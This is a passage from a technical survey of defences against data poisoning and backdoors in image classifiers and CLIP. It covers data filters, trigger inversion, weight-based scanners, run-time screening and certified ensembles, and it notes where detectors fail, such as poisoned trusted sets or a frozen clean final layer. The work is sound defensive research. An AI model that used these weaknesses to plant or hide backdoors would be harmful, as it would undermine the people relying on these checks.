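θ* = arg min (1/|B|) Σ_{x∈B} L(f(x, θ)) − (1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} L(f(x, θ))

The first term lowers the loss on trusted images, and the second raises it on all suspect images. Clean suspect images resemble the trusted ones, so the two effects roughly cancel for them. Poisoned images resemble nothing in the trusted set, so their loss goes up. The loss can be the variance of the network's raw class scores, which requires no labels.

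This simple version struggles when poisons are rare, because clean images dominate every batch. It also struggles with poisons that take many epochs to learn, since by then the network has memorised which set each image came from. Pan and colleagues therefore add a second contest inside the first:

1. Take a training step that lowers the loss on a batch of trusted images.
2. Train a tiny network to tell a batch of suspect images from the trusted batch, using the outputs of a classifier already trained on the suspect data. Clean images occur in both batches, so the tiny network can't be sure about them. The images it assigns most confidently to the suspect batch are probably poisons.
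3. Raise the loss on those images only, then return to the first step with new batches.
4. At the end, ignore the half of the data with the highest loss, fit a Gaussian distribution to the losses of the other half, and flag every image whose loss is extremely unlikely under it.

To use ASSET, the defender needs about 1,000 clean images and has to assume that at most half the data is poisoned. Neither the clean images nor the data being checked needs labels, so ASSET also works for networks that learn from unlabelled images. The older detectors that Pan and colleagues adapted to this setting all had average detection rates below 26%. Pan and colleagues did not apply ASSET to CLIP.

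Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think detection is possible. The lowest average error that any test can achieve in distinguishing two distributions P₁ and P₂ is ½(1 − ‖P₁ − P₂‖), where ‖P₁ − P₂‖ is their total variation distance. If no poisoned image could ever occur in clean data, that distance is 1 and a perfect detector exists. But the result does not help a defender find that detector from 1,000 images, and it does not cover attacks that change only labels if the detector uses only the images.

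### The shape of the loss curve

Gao and colleagues had a different defender in mind: a company that buys labelled data from many contributors and sells it on to many developers. Such a company wants to clean the data once, whatever its customers will train, and it may have no trusted images at all. Their method, Telltale, records the loss of every image after each epoch of ordinary training and treats the record as a signal:

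1. Discard the part of each curve that comes before the loss on validation data levels off. In a typical run of 120 epochs, about the last 30 remain.
2. Compress the curve into a short vector with an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise an input well enough to rebuild it.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to the vector and keep both the amplitudes and the phases.
4. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and doesn't need to know how many there are. Clean data should form one group.

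The main argument for the Fourier transform is empirical. Without it, detection of a simple backdoor fell to 83.3% and the false alarm rate rose to 40.1%. The choice of clustering algorithm also matters because, as in activation clustering, k-means always produces two groups, and it flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

The table gives the detection rate and then the false alarm rate of three methods on CIFAR-10, as measured by Gao and colleagues.

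| Test | ASSET | Confusion training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, 0.05% of the dataset poisoned | 90.72%, 1.46% | 12.00%, 8.31% | 95.52%, 0.61% |
| Partial backdoor, 2% of the dataset poisoned | 73.38%, 37.52% | 96.80%, 2.35% | 97.55%, 0.45% |
| No poisons | –, 37.02% | –, 6.59% | –, 1.24% |

ASSET's results in the last row would be a serious problem for a data company, since most datasets are probably clean. Gao and colleagues note that it might wrongly accuse honest contributors. Telltale reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. In the Narcissus test, it flagged about 24 poisoned images and 300 clean ones, so a flag is enough reason to delete an image but far from enough to blame the person who supplied it.

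Some of the poisons that Telltale misses are harmless. It missed 67 poisons from WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture, but the trained network did not assign 40 of them to the attacker's class.

### Comparing each image with verified ones

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use trusted images as a direct standard of comparison. Their starting point is that clean pictures of one class differ greatly from each other, and that this variety can hide a trigger. A bird on a branch and a bird in flight may be further apart in feature space than a clean bird and a poisoned one. SCR tries to subtract the variety first:

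1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and compute a feature vector hᵢ for each image.
2. Find the blend of trusted images from the same class that comes closest to it. This means choosing weights αᵢⱼ that are never negative and add up to 1, so as to minimise ‖hᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖², where hⱼ is the feature vector of trusted image j.
3. Subtract the blend to get the residual rᵢ, the part of the image that clean examples can't explain.
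4. Model the residuals of each class as two groups, one centred on zero and one displaced by a common shift u. Treat a class as attacked only if its shift is far larger than is typical of the other classes.
5. In an attacked class, measure how far each residual extends in the direction of u. Flag the image if the result exceeds a limit calculated from the trusted images.

An unusual but clean image can leave a large residual, so SCR looks for many residuals that point in the same direction, as expected when poisoned images share a trigger. Scoring images by residual size alone reduced average detection on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 70.2%. Removing step 4 raised the false alarm rate from 2.0% to 47.1%.

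With 30 trusted images per class, SCR detected at least 98% of the poisons in every test, across 12 backdoor attacks and three datasets. It flagged nothing when the data was clean. It also worked when poisons were the majority of a class, which causes spectral signatures to flag the clean images instead. In one CIFAR-100 test, 2,500 poisons carried the label of a class with only 500 genuine images, and SCR found 99.4% of them. SCR uses the trusted images to locate the clean data, so it doesn't mistake the poisons for clean images even when they are the majority.

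The low false alarm rates are slightly misleading because SCR deletes images only from classes it flags as attacked. On CIFAR-10, an average rate of 2% is nearly 1,000 clean images, and if they all come from one class, that class loses about a fifth of its clean images. After retraining, accuracy on the attacked class was 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when the team removed all the poisons and no clean images.

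SCR also assumes that the attacker has a single target class and that the poisons share a detectable shift. Gradient-matching poisons, which have no trigger, may not produce such a shift. The trusted set grows with the number of classes, from 300 images for CIFAR-10 to 30,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

It is hard to judge how much of SCR's lead other groups will reproduce. When Yang and colleagues ran confusion training with 300 trusted images, it found none of the poisons from the Adap-Blend attack on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues had reported that it found 92.7% of them with 250 trusted images, so the small trusted set can't fully explain the failure. Settings and poison rates evidently matter a great deal.

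### What two known poisons add

A trusted set of clean images shows only what normal data looks like, so a detector that relies on it has to flag every departure as suspicious. Han and colleagues argue that anyone who inspects images carefully enough to certify some as clean will also confirm a few as poisoned, and that the poisoned ones are more informative. Their method, SAGE, uses both kinds. On CIFAR-10, its verified set contains 22 images: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones.

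So small a set can't train a classifier, which would simply memorise it. SAGE instead trains a feature network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, and teaches it to place pictures of the same category close together. It then freezes the network and lets the verified images vote on each suspect image i:

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(zᵢ, zⱼ))·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(zᵢ, zⱼ))

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are feature vectors, sim is cosine similarity, and gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. The scale τ, learned along with the network, determines how much more weight the nearest images get. SAGE removes the suspect image if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons, 0.7 to the two clean images of its class and 0.2 to all the others. Each poison then has about 13 times the weight of each clean image from that class, and ĝᵢ is 0.93.

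Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against three triggerless attacks, feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, with 500 poisons each. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and discarded less than 2% of the training data in total. The attack success rate was then at most 5%. Without a defence, gradient matching had succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials and bullseye polytope in at least 95%, but feature collision in no more than 35%. Deep k-NN, which had caught nearly all such poisons in its designers' test, found at most 115 of the 500 in this one.

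Networks trained from scratch on the cleaned data classified about 90% of images correctly, compared with 95% before cleaning. The deletions probably did not cause the drop, because accuracy fell by about the same amount with Deep k-NN, which removed only 200 to 250 images in those tests.

SAGE was less successful against clean-label backdoors. Han and colleagues poisoned 10% of one class, or 1% of the whole dataset, with Narcissus and with three versions of Wicked Oddities, which uses an ordinary trigger but picks the images where the trigger will have the most effect. The table shows the attack success rate after each defence.

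| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Confusion training | SPECTRE | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 9.9% | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| Wicked Oddities, BadNets trigger | 89.7% | 27.2% | 80.7% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, Blended trigger | 93.8% | 46.2% | 56.8% | 56.1% | 93.8% |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG trigger | 93.7% | 34.0% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 93.8% |

SAGE is the only one of the four that helped substantially against every attack, and it kept clean accuracy between 92.8% and 94.9%. But a backdoor that works on 27% to 46% of pictures is still usable, because an attacker who can try several pictures needs only one to succeed.

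### When the trusted set is not clean

Every method that relies on trusted images depends on somebody having checked them properly. Several of the researchers who devised Narcissus tested this assumption in the 2023 paper that introduced Meta-Sift, by poisoning the trusted sets of five defences. According to Han and colleagues, performance collapsed when less than 1% of a trusted set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 trusted images made one detector, which examines the frequencies in an image, perform worse than a random baseline.

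Contaminated trusted images could seriously undermine both methods. If a trusted image contains the trigger, confusion training gives that image random labels, which works against the link between the trigger and its target label that the method needs to preserve. SCR could use a poisoned reference image to reconstruct the trigger's contribution to other images, removing that contribution from their residuals.

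People can't reliably keep such poisons out. In the inspection study mentioned earlier, which comes from the same paper, 48 annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that alter the picture and keep the label. That is close to chance, so a defender who picks trusted images from the suspect data and has people inspect them does little better than picking at random. A random set of 1,000 images is almost certain to contain at least one poison at a poison rate of 1%, and has a 39% chance of containing one even at 0.05%.

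Meta-Sift searches a poisoned dataset for a clean subset of a chosen size, which can then serve as the trusted set for another defence. It assumes that a network trained only on clean images will have a high loss on poisoned ones, so it looks for a split of the data in which training on the first part leads to a high loss on the second. Han and colleagues instead used Meta-Sift to remove poisons, deleting the 1,000 images it ranked least likely to be clean. This removed at most 105 of 500 triggerless poisons on CIFAR-10, and about 3 of 250 on Tiny ImageNet. These results are weak evidence about how well Meta-Sift finds clean subsets, however, because a method can pick out 1,000 clean images without being able to rank the poisons last.

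A defender can also make the trusted set from scratch. Qi and colleagues suggest taking new photographs and labelling them in-house, which keeps the attacker out unless a trusted employee or supplier is malicious. But new photographs may not resemble pictures from the web, and methods such as ASSET and confusion training need trusted images that represent the clean data. Pan and colleagues drew their trusted images from the test set of the same benchmark, so the match was as close as possible.

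Han and colleagues prefer to keep the set small, so that an expert can study each image at length. A small set is also less likely to include a poison. At a poison rate of 1%, 20 randomly chosen images have an 18% chance of including one, even if nobody checks them. But SAGE also needs two confirmed poisons. At that rate, an expert who recognises every poison would have to examine about 200 images to find two, and one who misses 86% would need about 1,400. At a poison rate of 0.1%, both numbers are ten times larger. Errors also matter more in a small set, because with two clean references per class, one undetected poison makes up half of the references for that class. Han and colleagues did not test the effect of such an error.

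## The view that the trained model should be inspected

Every method described so far starts from the training data, but many developers never see that data because they buy a finished classifier or download one from a model-sharing site. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason TrojAI, a large US government research programme, concentrated on trained models and did little work on finding poisoned images.

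Supporters of this view also argue that a backdoor is harder to hide in a trained network than in its training data. An attacker can spread 25 faint changes across 50,000 pictures, but the attack works only if the trained network responds to the trigger, and a defender who has the network can test it for as long as necessary. Inspection can also catch attacks that don't involve the training data. If someone edits a network's weights after training, there are no poisoned images for a data filter to find.

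### Rebuilding the trigger

Suppose someone wants a clean network to call every photograph a deer, and may paste the same patch onto each one. The patch would probably have to cover much of the picture. If the network has a backdoor for "deer", a patch the size of the trigger is enough. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this difference into a test. For each class y, the defender searches for the smallest patch that sends clean images of every other class to y. The patch consists of a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a pattern Δ, which holds the replacement colours:

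x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was. The search, known as trigger inversion, uses gradient descent to solve

min over m, Δ of Σₓ ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the network, ℓ is the classification loss and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. The first term makes the patch effective and the second keeps it small. The search adjusts λ as it runs so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images.

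This gives one mask size s_y for each class. Neural Cleanse then computes an anomaly index from medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect:

index(y) = |s_y − median(s)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. The defender flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

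In an example with seven classes, the mask sizes are 16, 55, 60, 64, 68, 72 and 80. The median is 64 and the distances from it are 48, 9, 4, 0, 4, 8 and 16, so the MAD is 8 and the denominator is 11.9. The class with the smallest mask has an index of 4.0, and the next smallest has 0.8. If the attacker had chosen a larger trigger that needed a mask of 50, the index would have been 1.2 and the backdoor would have gone undetected.

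Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, while their clean counterparts scored below 2. However, in a face recognition network with 1,283 names, the method also flagged 23 that nobody had attacked. A full search of that network took 5.2 hours because every class needs its own optimisation. Abandoning unpromising classes early cut this to 1.3 hours.

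The patch the search finds may differ from the attacker's. In one face network, the original trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, while the rebuilt one had a mask size of 311 and lay in a different part of the picture. The rebuilt trigger still set off the backdoor, so a defender can use it to locate the neurons involved or to retrain the network to ignore it.

### Triggers that are not small patches

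All six triggers were compact marks that covered about 1% to 7% of the picture. A colour filter or a slight warp changes nearly every pixel, and no small mask can reproduce that. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the search into feature space. (This is a different Wang.) They had noticed that when a trigger is present, a certain group of inner neurons takes similar values whatever else the picture shows. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network into a first part g, which computes features, and a second part h, which turns them into a prediction. It then looks for a function F that alters whole images and a mask m over neurons:

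min over F, m of L(h((1 − m)·g(x) + m·t), y), where t is the average of m·g(F(x))

F is itself a neural network, so it can represent a warp or a change of style. Three limits keep the search from finding a meaningless result: F(x) must stay close to x, the masked neurons must vary little from image to image, and the mask must cover few neurons. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if inserting t makes the model classify more than 80% of images as y. It averaged 93% accuracy across seven attacks.

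Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on pictures of every class. If it works only on stop signs, the defender has to search each pair of classes separately, so 43 kinds of traffic sign require 1,806 searches instead of 43. K-Arm, a method from the TrojAI programme, saves time by working on one candidate at a time and favouring those whose trigger is small or shrinking fast. Reese and colleagues put the reduction in scanning time at 62% to 99%.

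*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies trigger inversion to versions of CLIP that an outside company has adapted to a customer's categories. Using about 1,000 unlabelled images, it searches for a faint change to the images that raises each candidate category's score above all the others. The images needn't show any of the categories. A category that is far easier to reach than the others indicates a backdoor. The defender must supply the list of candidates, so an attack on a category missing from the list could go unnoticed.

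### Learning what a backdoored model looks like

MNTD, the method introduced in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), makes no attempt to rebuild a trigger. It treats detection as another classification problem, with whole models as the examples:

1. Train many small models for the same task, some on clean data and some with backdoors chosen at random from a wide range of triggers and targets.
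2. Give every model the same query images q₁ to q_k and join its outputs into one long vector.
3. Train a meta-classifier G to tell from this vector whether a model has a backdoor, and adjust the query images at the same time so that they draw out the difference.
4. Compute G(f(q₁), …, f(q_k)) for the suspect model f.

The meta-classifier is trained on a random mixture of attacks because one trained only on yellow-square triggers might detect nothing else. A variant that randomly picks part of the system at run time reached an AUROC of about 0.90 against attackers who knew how the detector worked.

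Other detectors of this kind read the weights directly. DFBScanner, from Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, needs only the final layer, which computes a score for each class i:

zᵢ = wᵢ·φ(x) + bᵢ

Here φ(x) is the image's feature vector, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias for class i. Each training step on a poisoned image moves the target class's weights towards the features of that image and raises its bias. The network must choose the target class for images of every kind that contain the trigger, so that class's weights or bias tend to look unusual. Which of them changes depends on the trigger and the network. DFBScanner therefore averages up to 62 statistics, such as the mean weight and the length of the weight vector, into one score per class. If the list of scores differs too much from the average list for clean models, it reports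 a backdoor and names the highest-scoring class as the target. This takes about a millisecond.

In a test with 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, DFBScanner detected 97.22% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 4.19% of the clean networks. The paper's headline false alarm rate of 0.95% comes from a smaller test, in which DFBScanner wrongly flagged two of 210 clean networks. In the smaller test, Neural Cleanse found only 45.33% of the backdoors, with a false alarm rate of 13.81%, and FeatureRE found 43.67%. Many of the attacks used triggers other than patches, which explains much of Neural Cleanse's result but not FeatureRE's. Results on one team's benchmark are evidently a poor guide to results on another's.

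The same caution applies to DFBScanner. Yu and colleagues set its thresholds with 1,024 reference models that had the same designs and kinds of backdoor as the tested models. Leaving half of the attacks out of the reference set only lowered detection on CIFAR-10 from 90.2% to 88.2%. But detection was only 66% for one small network design on that dataset, and the data-poisoning attacks all used a poison rate of 10%. Detection on CIFAR-10 also fell to 11.7% when the attacker copied the final layer of a clean network and froze it, which requires control of the training and not just the data.

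False alarms matter here for the same reason as in data filtering. If one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, about one in 44 of the models flagged by a detector with DFBScanner's rates on the full test would have one. A millisecond scan is still useful for choosing which models to put through several hours of trigger inversion.

### Screening pictures as they arrive

A defender can also leave the model alone and check each picture that somebody submits to it. STRIP blends the picture with several clean ones and looks at the predictions. Ordinary objects become hard to recognise, so the network loses confidence, whereas a strong trigger keeps forcing the same answer. STRIP measures this by the average entropy over N blends,

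H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₖ pₙₖ log₂ pₙₖ

where pₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k for blend n. A network that is certain of its answer has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its confidence equally among four classes has an entropy of 2. Low entropy is therefore the warning sign. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that STRIP fails when the trigger lies near the centre of the picture or overlaps the main object.

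SCALE-UP uses similar reasoning but multiplies the pixel values by several factors. Ordinary pictures wash out and their labels change, while pictures with a trigger tend to keep theirs. The score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label. Yu and colleagues object that screening methods often confuse a trigger with ordinary uncertainty in the model. Screening also comes last, when the attacker is already using the backdoor, but a flagged picture gives the defender a real example of the trigger.

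The methods differ a good deal in what a defender must have and what comes out.

| Method | What the defender needs | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and labelled clean images | Target class and an approximate trigger |
| FeatureRE | Weights and a few clean images per class | Affected classes and a function that adds the trigger |
| CLIP-Inspector | Weights, about 1,000 unlabelled images and candidate categories | Verdict on the model |
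| MNTD | The model's outputs and many models trained for comparison | Verdict on the model |
| DFBScanner | Final-layer weights and reference models | Verdict on the model and the likely target class |
| STRIP | The model's output probabilities and some clean images | Verdict on one picture |
| SCALE-UP | The model's predicted labels | Verdict on one picture |

### The TrojAI programme

Most of these results come from teams that built both the detector and the test. TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, separated the two jobs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams submitted detectors as sealed programs. NIST ran the detectors on models withheld from the teams, using machines without internet access, and published the scores. By the end of the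 programme, NIST had produced 19,264 models for image recognition, language, game-playing agents and malware detection.

The early image models classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The triggers were coloured polygons or photo filters that tinted the whole picture, and one model could contain up to four triggers. Some worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. To make a model learn such a condition, NIST also put the trigger on other signs and left their labels correct. NIST gave the teams 1,000 example models to study in the first round. It later gave them fewer, in some cases only one clean model and one backdoored one, because a real defender would rarely have more.

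The best trigger inversion entries had AUROCs of 0.91, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 in the first four image classification rounds, and 0.86 in the fifth, in September 2022. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 gives the clean model the more suspicious score in 7 of 100 random pairs of one clean and one backdoored model. This is much better than guessing, but not accurate enough to certify a model for a critical use.

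Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, and that its main drawback is computing time. Weight analysis is fast and did best on small models with a good reference set, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Detectors built for one kind of AI often failed on another. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, and a defender who tries it can't be sure that nothing is left. Although their programme set out to show what inspecting models could do, Reese and colleagues recommend against relying on any single safeguard. They advise organisations to combine model tests with careful sourcing of data, checks on where a model came from, and filtering at run time.

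### Triggers that nobody planted

False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI. A network may learn to associate cows with grass, and a patch of grass can then work much like a trigger even though nobody attacked the data. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged as backdoored. In most rounds, these models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, they had undergone more adversarial training (training on deliberately disturbed images to make a network more robust) than other clean models.

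The researchers then searched for patches that would change the sign predicted by models from the September 2022 round. On backdoored models, the search often rediscovered the planted trigger. Among successful small patches on signs that had a real trigger, 73% produced the trigger's target label. With those patches excluded, the rest worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, so finding an effective patch is weak evidence of an attack.

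Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, is designed to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones, which reflect real differences between classes. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, pasting one's nose onto the other's photograph will change the predicted name. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose values a defender can swap between two classes to exchange their labels. If the rebuilt trigger acts on largely the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. A natural trigger is no reason to accuse the model's supplier, but an attacker could still exploit it, so a developer may want to repair it.

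### Faults without a trigger, and the way back to the data

Trigger inversion looks for one change that affects many pictures, so it has nothing to rebuild in targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger. At the ICCV computer vision conference in 2021, Zhu, Ning and colleagues described attacks on chosen samples as a case that existing backdoor detectors miss. A defender who doesn't know which picture the attacker has in mind can hardly test for it. Trigger inversion could also miss weak backdoors. The patch that Carlini and Terzis planted in CLIP worked about half the time, below FeatureRE's threshold of 80%, although a search might find a stronger version of it. Theorists have also proved that a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test of the model will find.

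Correctly identifying a backdoored model doesn't remove the poisoned images from the dataset, and they will corrupt the next network trained on it too. Trigger inversion helps somewhat because it identifies the target class. In Dey and Islam's experiments, SPECTRE became much more precise when given the class to search.

Poison traceback starts from a failure that somebody has observed, such as a marked stop sign that the network read as a speed limit sign, and asks which training examples caused it. Let x* be the failing picture and y* the wrong label. A small training step on example i, with step size η, makes the wrong answer more likely if it reduces the loss L(x*, y*), and to a first approximation the reduction is

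η ∇L(x*, y*)·∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Examples with large positive values are the main suspects. An investigator can check them by retraining without them, or by using a cheaper procedure that approximates their removal, and seeing whether the failure disappears.

This check can mislead when there are many poisoned images. If 500 images carry the trigger and the investigator removes 250, the backdoor may still work, and the removed images will seem harmless. It is safer to ask whether the remaining examples could produce the failure on their own, and to keep narrowing the set until only the necessary ones are left. *UTrace* (2024) addresses this problem for organisations that train a model together without sharing their data.

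Traceback needs the original training examples, so a developer who only downloaded the model can't do it. Even the original trainer may be unable to if the dataset was a list of web addresses and nobody kept copies of the pictures. Unlike trigger inversion, traceback can in principle handle targeted poisoning, because it starts from the misclassified picture, but only after the attack has succeeded and somebody has noticed.

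## The view that only a proven bound is enough

Researchers judged nearly all the defences described so far by testing them against known attacks, and good results, such as Deep k-NN's, often failed to carry over to later tests. Steinhardt and colleagues argued in 2017 that more such tests can't show that a defence is secure, because the range of possible attacks is almost unlimited and the next attacker may use one that nobody tried. Supporters of this view want a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget.

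The budget is usually a number of training examples. The defender still has to judge how many examples an attacker could realistically change, which the proof doesn't help with, but no longer has to guess how the attacker would change them.

### A limit on the damage after filtering

Steinhardt and colleagues considered a defender who deletes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. The attacker knows the filter and the clean data, and adds εn poisons to n clean examples. Let F be the set of all examples that the filter would let through. Nobody can search every possible set of εn poisons in F, so they derived an upper limit on the loss instead:

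1. If the dataset is large enough, the classifier's loss on new examples is close to its loss on the clean training data.
2. That loss is no higher than the loss on the clean data and the surviving poisons together, because a loss is never negative.
3. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the trained classifier's total is no higher than the total for any other parameters θ.
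4. For a fixed θ, the most harmful set of poisons is εn copies of the single worst example in F.

Every θ therefore gives an upper limit

U(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

where the sum runs over the clean examples. The defender looks for the θ that makes the limit lowest, by repeatedly finding the worst example for the current θ and then adjusting θ. The examples found along the way form an actual attack, which shows how close an attacker can come to the limit. The derivation also assumes that deleting clean outliers hardly changes the classifier.

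This calculation produced the 7% limit mentioned earlier for handwritten 1s and 7s, with a filter that used the true class centres. Under the same conditions, the limit for photographs of dogs and fish was 10%, and no attack that the researchers ran pushed the error above 4% on either dataset. Text was much harder to protect. On a set of IMDB reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the tens of thousands of mostly irrelevant word features gave the attacker many ways to alter the poisons without the filter removing them. When the filter estimated the centres from poisoned data, an attack raised the error on dogs and fish from 1% to 22%, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* later presented attacks that defeated other filters of this kind.

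This certificate helps a researcher compare filters on a benchmark, but it can't show that a classifier trained on web data is safe from poisoning. Calculating it requires the clean examples, which the developer of such a classifier can't identify, and the proof doesn't hold for the non-convex losses of neural networks. The certificate also bounds only the average error, which targeted poisoning hardly affects.

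### One vote per poison

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, made no attempt to find the poisons and instead limited how much each one can do. Their method gives a separate certificate for every test picture:

1. Compute a whole number from each training example with a fixed rule, called a hash function. Divide it by k, and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k parts.
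2. Train one network on each part.
3. Show the test picture to all k networks and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in the list of classes.

Levine and Feizi used the sum of an image's pixel values as the hash. Other rules also work if they depend only on the example itself. If the rule depended on an image's position in the dataset, inserting one image could move all the later ones to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so they sorted the images within each part and fixed the random seed.

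Suppose the attacker inserts one example. It lands in one part, and the other k − 1 parts stay exactly as they were, along with their networks and their votes. The same is true of a deletion. At worst, the affected network moves its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, the result can't change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

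ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

where 1[c′ < c] is 1 if class c′ comes before c in the list, and otherwise 0. This term handles ties.

For example, suppose 160 of 250 networks vote "stop sign", 80 vote "speed limit" and 10 vote for other classes. Forty insertions or deletions could at worst produce a tie at 120. The result survives all 40 if "stop sign" comes before "speed limit" in the list of classes and so wins the tie; otherwise it survives 39. An altered picture counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the new version may land in a different part of the training data, so a certificate of 40 covers only 20 altered pictures.

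The argument holds regardless of what the 40 examples show or how much the attacker knows. It doesn't require clean data either. If a developer's dataset already contains 40 poisoned examples and the developer sees this vote, they can conclude that the networks would have chosen "stop sign" without those examples too.

Accuracy falls because each network trains on only a small part of the data. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, each network trained on about 1,000 images and was right 56% of the time on average. Their vote was right 70% of the time, while an ordinary network trained on all 50,000 images reaches about 95%. Certified accuracy at nine insertions or deletions was 50%, meaning that the ensemble classified half of the test images correctly with a certificate of at least nine. Handwritten digits are easy enough to classify that 1,200 networks trained on 50 images each still reached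 95.85% by voting, and half of the test images had certificates of at least 448.

### Getting more out of the same data

Levine and Feizi's proof assumes that every poison takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. But a poison gains the attacker nothing if it lands with a network that was already voting for the runner-up. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, found a way to take this into account. (This Wang worked on neither Neural Cleanse nor FeatureRE.) They split the data into kd small parts and give each part to d of kd networks. Every network still sees 1/k of the data on average, and a poison still reaches 1/k of the networks, but it now reaches a known group of d networks whose clean votes the defender can count. A poison in part j reduces the lead, measured as a share of all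 votes, by at most

(1/k)(1 + s_j − r_j)

where s_j is the share of those d networks that vote for the winner and r_j the share that vote for the runner-up. If 10 of 16 vote for the winner and 4 for the runner-up, the reduction is 1.375/k, compared with 2/k in the original proof. The certificate adds up the largest reductions until they use up the lead.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both methods.

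| Insertions or deletions | Partition aggregation, 50 networks | Finite aggregation, 1,600 networks | Partition aggregation, 250 networks | Finite aggregation, 4,000 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | 70.2% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

The gains are small considering that they require 16 or 32 times as many networks. The last row matters most for comparison with actual attacks. Narcissus alters 25 CIFAR-10 images, which counts as 50 changes. Fifty networks can't certify any picture against that many, since even a unanimous vote withstands at most 25 changes. With 250 networks, the certificate covers about one test image in seven, and the ensemble misclassifies 44% of ordinary pictures.

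Bagging, an older way to build an ensemble, trains each network on a random sample of the data. An example can appear in several samples, so the certificate depends on the probability that a sample contains no poison. The defender must estimate the vote shares from a limited number of networks, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Wang and colleagues report that random sampling certified less than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisons and less than 25% against 20, with a 0.1% chance of error. Partition aggregation certified about 46% and 34%, with no chance of error from estimation. They also point out that the errors add up in a service that classifies images indefinitely.

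All these figures are calculated as if the attacker could poison the dataset anew for each test picture, making the full number of allowed changes each time. A real attacker has to poison it once for all of them, so the true accuracy under attack can be higher. For a single change, with 50 networks on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found a guaranteed accuracy of 68.8% over the whole test set, compared with 67.9% when each picture is treated separately.

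### Could a better defence tolerate many more poisons?

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) suggest that certificates this small mostly reflect the difficulty of the task, rather than the crudeness of voting as a defence. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples that even the best learning method needs to classify a given picture reliably. They conjecture that no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than a constant times N/n poisons on that picture. If N/n examples are poisons, a random sample of n will contain about one poison on average, so the defender can't count on finding enough clean examples to learn from.

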